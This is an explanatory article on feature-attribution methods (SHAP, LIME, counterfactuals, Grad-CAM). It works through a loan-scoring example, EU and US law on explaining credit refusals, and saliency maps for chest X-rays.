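Versions of SHAP also differ in how they handle correlated features. Suppose the bank also records postcodes, the formula ignores them, and everybody with a low income lives in one postcode where nobody else lives. The marginal version fills in absent features without regard to such correlations, so it gives the postcode a contribution of zero. The conditional version fills them in with values that fit what is already known about the applicant. Knowing the postcode is then as informative as knowing the income, so the two features split the contribution equally, even though the formula ignores the postcode.

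The conditional version therefore does not guarantee that a feature the model ignores gets a contribution of zero, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* points out. The marginal version does, but it may run the model on people who could not exist, such as someone from that postcode with a high income. The original SHAP paper used the conditional version, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), whereas the most common software packages use the marginal one.

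### LIME, a line fitted around one case

Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. As Collaris and colleagues describe it, the method creates new cases around the one being explained and runs the model on them. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the cases closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients, one for each feature, are the explanation.

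LIME normally uses many cases, but four are enough to show how it works: the refused applicant and three people who each lack one of the applicant's problems.

| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| All three problems | 550 |
| No low income | 620 |
| No missed payments | 640 |
| No short history | 570 |

A linear model with three coefficients and a constant can match four such scores exactly, so the weights make no difference. The result is

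730 − 70I − 90M − 20H

The coefficients add up to −180, not −150. Removing either the low income or the missed payments removes the interaction penalty, so the fitted line includes the penalty in both coefficients. This makes the line inaccurate further away from the applicant. It predicts 730 for somebody with no problems, whose true score is 700, and 710 for somebody with only a short history, whose true score is 680.

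However, these coefficients give the correct score when only one feature changes. A customer who adds 90 to 550 gets 640, the true score without missed payments.

| Calculation | Low income | Missed payments | Short history | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with no problems | −55 | −75 | −20 | −150 |
| Shapley values, compared with missed payments only | −70 | 0 | −20 | −90 |
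| LIME, fitted to single changes | −70 | −90 | −20 | −180 |

None of these rows contains an error. They measure different things, so no single row shows the "real" importance of missed payments. The Shapley values divide the difference between two scores, so they must add up to that difference. The LIME coefficients estimate how the score responds when the inputs vary near the applicant's values, and they need not add up to any particular total.

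LIME's coefficients also depend on the size of the neighbourhood it uses around the case. If it used all eight possible applicants and weighted them equally, the coefficients would be −55, −75 and −20, the same as the first row of Shapley values. To interpret the coefficients, a customer would need to know the size of the neighbourhood as well as the name of the method.

### The refusal in one sentence

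The bank could instead write, "If you had not missed any payments, your score would have been 640 and we would have approved the loan."

This is an explicit counterfactual explanation. The bank can check it by running the model again with M set to 0. The customer doesn't need to know about reference cases or add anything up. The new score also accounts for the interaction, because the bank calculated it from the full formula.

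But the sentence doesn't tell the customer that the low income and the short history also lowered the score, or by how much. A higher income and a longer history could also have brought the score to 640, despite the missed payments. By mentioning only one route, the bank has chosen it for the customer. It may not be the easier one, since nobody can undo a payment they missed last year. The sentence describes how the past would have had to be different, and turning it into advice would require knowing how long the bank counts missed payments against an applicant.

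Xuan and colleagues note that readers of counterfactuals often take the features mentioned to be the most important ones. That would be correct for the sentence about missed payments. But if the bank had mentioned only income and credit history, the customer might conclude that the missed payments hardly mattered. Xuan and colleagues therefore recommend showing a counterfactual together with an attribution, so that each corrects the misreading the other can cause. The idea is sensible, but they had not yet tested it on users.

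Dhar and colleagues consider counterfactuals suitable for patients and customers because counterfactuals link the input to the result and to possible alternatives. They recommend LIME and SHAP mainly for developers and auditors. The loan example supports this division, although an auditor can misread −75 as easily as a customer can.

### The disagreement problem

With the loan formula, it is possible to see why the methods differ. People who work with real models usually see only the difference.

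*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists from US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen two explanations disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

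The interviewees checked whether the methods chose the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same signs, rather than comparing the numbers themselves. All but one said that values from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME produces the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP produces contributions that have to add up.

By this standard, the LIME coefficients for the refused loan agree perfectly with the first set of Shapley values. In both, missed payments come first, low income second and short history third, and all three are negative. But a customer who adds back 75 expects a refusal, while one who adds back 90 expects an approval. The two sets of Shapley values come from the same method with different reference cases, but they disagree badly, since missed payments rank first in the first set and last in the second.

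Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets, including German Credit, which describes 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending that has only seven features. Their disagreement on neural networks was also similar to or greater than their disagreement on logistic regression, a simpler model. This fits the loan example, where LIME and the Shapley values would both give −40, −60 and −20 if there were no interaction, at least with the problem-free reference case.

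In a further study, 25 people saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it had come out. Another third were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility and not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

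The paper reports that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. This figure comes from only 14 people who had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two tried to measure faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This could spare developers some confusion and may also produce simpler models that are easier to explain. But agreement alone does not show that a customer will draw the right conclusion. The methods already agree on the order of the three loan features.

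### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the loan customer's difficulty is much more general. It examines what someone who sees only an attribution can learn about how the model would respond to a change, for example whether a higher income would raise the score.

Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the result and the average result for the reference data. It is linear if, in a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's effect.

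A feature's contribution does not show whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the score, even in a model with only one feature. Suppose a bank scores people only on their income, and gives 600 points to the reference case, who earns £20,000, and 650 to an applicant who earns £30,000. A complete method must give income a contribution of +50, because income is the only feature. The contribution is +50 whether the score rises or falls when income goes above £30,000, but the customer will naturally take it to mean that more income is better.

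The proof extends this to models with many features. For any behaviour near the applicant and any contribution one cares to name, there is a model that combines the two. Somebody who wants to tell models in which the score rises with income from models in which it falls therefore faces a limit:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling one. Each is calculated for the model of that type that is hardest to recognise. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, and no method of reading the attribution can guarantee a better result.

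The theorem assumes features that take many values and a flexible enough type of model, such as a neural network. It does not directly cover the loan formula, whose features are all 0 or 1. It also does not apply to linear models, because most attribution methods describe them correctly. Finally, the theorem describes the worst case, and attribution methods might work better on the models that banks train.

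Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested real neural networks, ten for each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications. They checked whether the attributions could be used to tell if slightly raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, as one might expect of a method based on the neighbourhood of a case, but on images it was about as bad as SHAP.

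Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero as having no effect on the survival results. Their theorem shows that the values were not enough to support this conclusion, not that the conclusion was wrong.

### Zero for the feature that settled the result

A separate criticism applies even to Shapley values that are computed exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, 2023) showed that a feature can get a value of zero although the prediction depends on it, while a feature irrelevant to the prediction gets a larger value.

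A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the result, whatever happens to the other features. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that has no superfluous members, and irrelevant otherwise. The loan refusal has two such sets, one combining missed payments with a low income and the other combining missed payments with a short history. All three features are therefore relevant, and missed payments belong to both sets.

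*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong. A model has two features, A and B, each either 0 or 1. If A is 1, the result is 1 regardless of B. If A is 0, the result is −0.5 when B is 0 and 1.5 when B is 1. In the case to be explained, both features are 1, so the result is 1 and A alone determines it.

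The reference here is the average over all four possible inputs, 0.75. Fixing A first moves the expected result from 0.75 to 1, a contribution of +0.25. Fixing B first moves it to 1.25, and then fixing A lowers it to 1, a contribution of −0.25. A's two contributions cancel out, so its Shapley value is 0. B contributes +0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. B therefore gets all the credit, even though A settled the result and B could not have changed it.

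To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 functions that turn four yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no result, excluding the two that always give the same answer. In 61.7% of these functions, at least one input had an irrelevant feature with a larger Shapley value (ignoring signs) than a relevant one. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest value of all four features for at least one input.

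The problem is less common in single explanations than these percentages suggest, because a function is counted if even one of its 16 possible inputs shows the problem. Across individual inputs, the paper's table shows that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of cases and had the largest value of all in about 0.16%. A 10% chance of a misleading ranking would still be worrying for a bank, but nobody knows whether real credit models resemble a random function of four features.

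### Replies to the critics

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), another paper by the critics, reports and rejects the objection that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. It argues that a value of zero for a decisive feature will mislead people whatever the number officially means, and that such cases disprove the usual interpretation, in which a feature with no influence gets zero.

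The second point seems weaker than the first. The Shapley property applies only to features that never change the model's output. In the small example, B changes the output when A is 0, so a nonzero value for B does not violate the property. The value does conflict with readers' natural expectation that a feature contributing to this result could have changed it, and few charts include a warning about this.

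*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws solely to the characteristic function, the rule that assigns a value v(S) to each group of features S. SHAP uses the expected result as that value. The proposed replacement sets v(S) to 1 if the group is sufficient for the result and to 0 if it is not. Shapley's averaging over all orders stays the same.

For the refused loan, this gives missed payments 2/3, because they complete a sufficient set in four of the six orders, and the other two features 1/6 each. The new values reflect the refusal well, but they are equal for low income and short history, although one takes off at least twice as many points as the other. The new values are more useful for showing a customer what decided the refusal, and the old ones for showing where the points went. This tends to support the view that the old and new values measure different things.

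Létoffé and colleagues also report "essentially no correlation" between the rankings from SHAP and those from nuSHAP, their tool for estimating the new values, but their figures are more mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the top features was about 0 for images of handwritten digits but 0.84 for a dataset about iris flowers. The second figure is hard to reconcile with "essentially no correlation", even though the iris data has only four features, which makes overlap easier.

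They quote a defence of SHAP that points to its contributions to discoveries in science and business, and to the original paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They rightly answer that popularity does not establish rigour, and call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions researchers have drawn with SHAP.

*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post by Molnar in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, makes a more practical case for keeping the existing methods. Molnar argues that finding a situation in which a method misleads people doesn't show that it does more harm than good overall, but concedes that the overall balance is almost impossible to measure. In Molnar's experience, different methods usually give a fairly coherent picture of a model. For a linear model, a SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times its value, minus the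 average effect of that feature. Interactions make the interpretation "a bit tricky", and the problem they caused for the loan customer was more serious than that.

### Correlated features and direct tests

Even when the outcome depends linearly on the features, explanation methods can rank the features incorrectly if they are correlated, whether strongly or weakly. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, created artificial datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so they knew the true weights. They trained four kinds of model, ranked the features using SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and checked whether the rankings matched the true order. They repeated this 500 times.

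With independent features, the rankings matched almost perfectly. With correlated features, the typical agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlations between features were mostly mild, with a median of about 0.20. In many runs, some of the three most important features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten.

This result is a serious warning for anyone who uses attributions to learn what makes people default on loans. It is weaker evidence about whether the explanations were faithful to the models, because Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the weights that had generated the data, not with what each trained model had learned. If a model relies on the monthly repayment as a stand-in for the size of the loan, a faithful explanation should rank the repayment highly, even though the loan size was the true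 cause.

They suggest grouping related features and reporting one contribution per group, though they admit that defining the groups can be a research task in itself. They also recommend examining how a model's output changes under planned "what if" variations in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their theorems, arguing that a user who can say exactly what they want to know should run the model on the relevant cases instead of trying to infer the answer from an attribution.

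This can take many runs of the model. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten features takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the test still misses up to a tenth of the sensitive models. Answering the refused applicant's question takes only three runs, each with one problem removed. The scores are 620, 640 and 570, and only the 640 is enough for the loan.

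## What a company must tell a refused customer

A bank that refuses a loan could give the applicant a list of how much each factor contributed to the decision, a counterfactual sentence or the whole scoring formula. The law in the European Union and the United States limits this choice by giving refused customers a right to some kind of explanation. The leading European case on what the explanation must contain began when a customer was refused a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month.

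### The phone contract

An Austrian phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, whom the court papers call CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

That phrase comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A company may still take such a decision if, for example, it needs to for a contract or the person has consented. The person can then ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to information about how the decision was reached.

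D&B had only supplied the assessment, and the operator had refused the customer. But the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, had dealt with this arrangement in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), the court held that an outside agency's score can itself count as the automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it.

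D&B claimed that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this was not enough for CK to understand the score. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. D&B had supplied nothing further, but the city decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged that decision, and an administrative court in Vienna had to work out what exactly D&B must tell her.

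The court appointed an expert, who said D&B would have to supply CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, D&B would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK had reason to want a check, because the information D&B had given her showed very good credit standing, yet the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

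### Why the formula was not enough

The Vienna court asked the CJEU what makes information "meaningful", and whether the customer must be able to verify it. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result in their case. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

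The CJEU based its argument partly on the GDPR's wording in different languages. The Dutch text asks for useful information and the Romanian text for relevant information, while the English word "meaningful" can mean understandable or having some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary. Its main argument was that the information is meant to help customers use their right to contest an automated decision, which they can't do properly if they don't understand the reasons for the decision.

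The expert's list would have given CK much of what she needed to recalculate her score, but she would have had to find the reason for the refusal herself. The list is therefore an implicit explanation, though a very complete one. The CJEU's stated objection to a formula is that it is neither concise nor intelligible, so the court did not draw the distinction in those terms. But its ruling means that D&B itself must turn the calculation into reasons, however complex the calculation is.

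The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must be faithful. A clear and sensible reason that had nothing to do with CK's score would not comply. If the Vienna court confirmed that the profile behind the refusal differed from the result D&B had shown CK, D&B would have to explain the difference.

CK can see the personal data that D&B holds on her and check it for mistakes, but she did not get a general right to recalculate the score. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum.

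### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling does not prescribe a format. The GDPR's preamble allows for "visualisation" where appropriate, so a chart is possible in principle. The only kind of explanation the CJEU mentioned with approval was a counterfactual. It said the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The sentence telling the loan applicant that a clean payment record would have brought approval is also a counterfactual.

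It is less clear whether a list of contributions would be enough. "Missed payments −75" is concise, but a customer cannot interpret it without knowing the reference case. A bank could add a sentence explaining the comparison, which would bring the list close to an explicit explanation. A very short formula is also a borderline case, because the ruling's objection is to complex formulas and the invented bank's formula fits on one line.

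National courts had also disagreed about scope. Górski describes a 2023 Amsterdam judgment that required companies to disclose only the overall weights, meaning those across all cases. These can mislead a customer, because a model may give income half the weight overall while credit history decides that customer's refusal. The CJEU requires companies to explain the individual result as well as the mechanism, so overall weights alone no longer seem to be enough.

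### Trade secrets

A company that considers part of the explanation secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. Other people's personal data, such as the list of comparison scores, goes through the same process. The customer may end up seeing only part of the explanation, but the company cannot use secrecy to justify telling them nothing.

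Austria had a law that, as a rule, denied people access to their data if that access would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a law, because a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance when each case must be weighed individually.

This procedure may also help check whether an explanation is faithful, which a customer cannot judge from the explanation alone. An authority that has the formula could compare it with what the company told the customer, although the ruling only requires the authority to balance the interests.

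### Article 86 of the AI Act

According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), many scholars doubt that the GDPR right is effective, partly because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company can avoid it by having an employee make a real decision with the score as one input.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies to some of these decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that based a decision on an AI system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the system is listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers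 harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the industry federation Leaseurope, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for systems on the Annex III list to 2 December 2027, but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

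It is uncertain how much anyone can do with Article 86 before December 2027. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the rules for classifying a system as high-risk among those postponed. A company could therefore argue that no system is officially high-risk yet, so there is nothing to explain. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The amended Act also exempts most systems already in use when the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, so an old credit-scoring system might stay outside Article 86 for years.

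Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski concludes that this excludes credit scoring, because the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of a creditworthiness assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. That right applies when the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, a much easier condition to meet than "solely". Article 86 probably matters more outside lending, for instance when a manager rejects a job applicant after reading an AI system's ranking.

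### Principal reasons in the United States

American law is older and requires a shorter explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, entitles refused applicants to a written statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" (quoted in *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*, a summary by the law firm WBK). The law therefore directly requires an explicit explanation of the refusal, though lenders do not have to describe their procedure.

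The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, applied this to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). Lenders that used complex algorithms owed applicants the same specific reasons as any other lender. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that this held even if the model was so opaque that the lender could not identify the reasons itself. A generic statement that the applicant had not met the lender's own standards was not acceptable. In 2023 a second circular warned lenders not to choose a reason from the regulation's sample form unless it was the real one.

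The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list. It was one of 67 guidance documents withdrawn together. In PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and says the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review. The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation of the law, but companies must still give specific reasons because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from either circular.

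### Turning contributions into reasons

A lender with a complex model can use feature attribution to write these statements. The lender calculates how much each feature contributed to the refused applicant's score, picks the few that lowered it most, and replaces each with a phrase such as "missed payments" or "income too low". The customer receives an explicit explanation that the lender made by interpreting an implicit one. Any mistake in that interpretation is hard to notice because the statement leaves out the numbers.

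The choice of reference case can change the stated reasons completely, even when the calculations are correct. Compared with somebody whose only problem is missed payments, the invented bank's refused applicant loses points only for low income and a short credit history, so the letter would give those two reasons. The bank could also compare the applicant with somebody who has a low income and a short history but has never missed a payment. That person scores 640 and gets a loan too, so missed payments account for the whole 90-point difference and would be the only reason in the letter.

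Turning numbers into words adds further claims. "Income too low" implies that a higher income would have helped, but a negative contribution does not guarantee this, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved for flexible models. The bank can check by running the model again with a higher income. If the bank uses the version of SHAP that shares credit between correlated features, it may also name a postcode that the model ignores. A vague phrase can hide the reason. "Credit history" could mean the missed payments or the short record, and the applicant would not know which to dispute.

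### Do short reasons inform anyone?

Górski thinks that technical explanations often amount to a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply but consumers learn nothing they can use. Even giving customers the source code, weights and training data would not be enough, because somebody would still have to relate them to the customer's situation. In research that Górski cites, lawyers who saw output from LIME, SHAP and a heat-map method did not know how to interpret it. This is good evidence against sending customers raw output, but weaker evidence against sending them a plain-language list of reasons, which the lawyers did not see.

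Górski instead proposes a justification that sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and argues from them to the decision. Judges must give reasons that hold up in law, but nobody expects them to describe the firing of their neurons. A judge who relies on an expert also cannot simply write that the expert decided, so a bank should not be able to justify a refusal by citing only a score. The comparison is persuasive about scores, but accepting legally sound reasons without an account of how the decision was produced is riskier with AI. A bank could write a legally sound justification for a refusal that the model had produced for some other reason. That letter would be plausible but not faithful, and it would fail the CJEU's test, which calls for the principles "actually applied".

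Defenders of short reasons can point out that lenders have long given them. According to Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022), the CFPB argued in its withdrawn 2022 circular that law-abiding companies had used advanced methods for years and still explained their decisions. This shows that lenders can produce reasons, but not that applicants benefit from them.

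Even a list of two or three words can help an applicant spot a mistake, since somebody who has always paid on time and reads "missed payments" knows immediately that the lender has the wrong data or the wrong person. The list is much less useful to somebody whose data is correct and who wants to know what to change, because it doesn't show how large a change would be enough or whether one change would do. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that the right to an explanation covers any evidence that helps people understand how a decision was made, not just the output of current explanation methods. On that view, the company owes the customer more than a list of reasons.

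A longer explanation with a precise target can still mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives the example of an applicant aged 32 with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year and save it, which would get her there at 34. She assumes that the bank will still accept a balance of $14,000 when she is two years older and earns more, and that saving even more could not hurt. With some models these assumptions are false, even though the bank's statement was correct for the data it had. She cannot tell from the statement which kind of model the bank uses.

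Günther and colleagues propose an "explanation card" that states how far the advice holds. They made one for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks, and adds that the advice holds for savings above that amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans don't affect the advice, but a new job or another dependant might. To write such a card, the lender has to examine how the model behaves around the applicant's case, which is more work than generating one counterfactual. The researchers leave it to future user studies to test whether the cards reduce misinterpretation.

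## Heat maps on chest X-rays

A lender can name every feature its model uses, such as income or missed payments, but an X-ray program works with pixels. A 224-by-224 image contains about 50,000 pixels, and no single one means anything to a doctor. Developers therefore usually explain such programs with heat maps, also called saliency maps.

One of the best-known ways to make a heat map is Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed for convolutional neural networks. These networks slide small filters over an image in successive layers. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and those in later layers respond to more complex ones such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer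 because its feature maps capture complex patterns and still preserve their positions, which the layers after it lose.

### How Grad-CAM works

1. Run the image through the network and store the last layer's feature maps. A(k, i, j) is the value of map k in row i and column j.
2. Choose a class, such as pneumonia, and calculate how fast its score y would change if each of these values rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, ∂y/∂A(k, i, j).
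3. Average the gradients over all Z cells of a map. The average is the map's weight:

   α(k) = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂A(k, i, j)

4. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the results cell by cell, and replace negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU:

   L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ α(k) A(k, i, j) )

5. Enlarge this small grid to the size of the image, blending the values between neighbouring cells, and colour it.

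Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps, each with two rows and two columns. Map 1 has a 4 at the top left, map 2 has a 2 at the bottom right, and all other cells are 0. The weights are 0.5 and −1, so the pattern in map 1 raises the pneumonia score and the pattern in map 2 lowers it.

| Cell | Map 1 × 0.5 | Map 2 × (−1) | Sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
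| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The heat map is red at the top left and blank everywhere else. The bottom right looks the same as the two empty corners, although the pattern there counted against pneumonia. If the program's score were the total of the four sums, it would be 2 − 2 = 0, meaning no net evidence of pneumonia, but the reader would still see a bright red corner.

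Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values to show only what supports a class, and found that maps with negative values sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object. This makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, because the dog is not part of the reason for "cat". But a doctor deciding between pneumonia and heart failure also needs to know what points away from pneumonia.

The averaging in step 3 can also mislead. Map 1 gets a weight of 0.5 whether all four of its gradients are 0.5 or the gradient is 2 at the bottom left and 0 elsewhere. In the second case, a slight change to the 4 at the top left would not affect the score, but Grad-CAM still colours that corner because it multiplies the whole map by the average.

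The colours don't show absolute strength either. Displays usually scale each map to its own highest value, so a map that peaks at 0.02 could look the same as one that peaks at 2. The grid is also coarse. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had 14 by 14 cells in the last layer, so on a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell would be 2.5 centimetres wide. The red area has a smooth outline only because the software enlarges the grid to fit the X-ray.

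### What lies under the red

A red area can be in the right place for several different reasons. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a drain. A program can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapse. Such a misleading cue is called a shortcut. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on two large collections of chest X-rays fell when images with drains were excluded.

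If a program detects a collapsed lung from the drain used to treat it, its heat map could well be red on the correct side of the chest. A doctor would see the collapsed lung there and assume that the program had recognised it. *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* (2023) notes that readers tend to credit a model with using whatever they themselves consider important. But such a program would be least useful for untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

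*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes a similar problem with lung scans. A model distinguished benign from malignant cases with 86% accuracy, and its maps highlighted the nodules. These maps might well satisfy a clinician, but they did not show which parts of a tumour the model had used, or whether those parts counted for or against cancer.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam challenged the view that medical AI must be explainable. They concluded that failures of current explanation methods can cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They recommended testing the models thoroughly, including on outside data, and warned against requiring explainability for clinical use.

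### Heat maps of a network with random weights

Selvaraju and colleagues had noticed that Grad-CAM marked the cat in red but was too coarse to show why the network had predicted "tiger cat" in particular. They therefore multiplied the Grad-CAM map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that draws fine detail. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, highlighted the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes, and so seemed to show what the network had recognised.

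Two years later, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, published two tests that cast doubt on this detail. One test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the image, and produces a new heat map at each stage. This gradually erases everything the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change a great deal.

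The other test trains a new network on the same images with their labels shuffled. In the experiments, these networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. In an example Adebayo and colleagues give about CT scans, an explanation that stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

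Grad-CAM's maps changed in both tests, and so did maps of the plain gradient, which show how strongly the score responds to each pixel. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change in the first test, no matter how many layers had random weights. The stripes and ears were therefore not evidence of what the network had learned about cats.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. A chest X-ray has many such edges, along the ribs, the heart and the border of any white patch, so a map that only traced them would look detailed and anatomically sensible.

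Some other methods gave mixed results because they multiply the gradient by the brightness of the pixel. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their products are also 0 and the digit remains visible even when the gradients are random. In the heat map for a photograph of a bird, the outline was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation. The pattern of positive and negative values had stopped resembling the original almost immediately, but a viewer could easily have missed this.

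Grad-CAM passed these tests, but by one measure of visual similarity, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Passing also shows only that a map depends on the network, not that it describes the network correctly. The tests would not detect the problem with the averaged gradients, for example.

Failing the weight test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task and the data. On images made to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the label, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. Perhaps some methods failed the original test unfairly, because a picture with a single object offers little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned.

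### Comparison with radiologists' outlines

Researchers also compare heat maps with outlines that people have drawn. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with everyday photographs. They drew a box around the largest highlighted region and counted an answer as wrong if either the class or the box was wrong. The error rate was 56.5%, lower than the 61.1% and 70.9% for two earlier methods on the same network. The network misclassified 30.4% of the photographs, so the box was wrong in more than a third of those it classified correctly.

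In October 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and others published a comparison of seven heat map methods for chest X-rays in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It covered ten conditions, including lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the abnormalities. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that Grad-CAM did best of the seven, but that its maps still differed significantly from the human benchmark.

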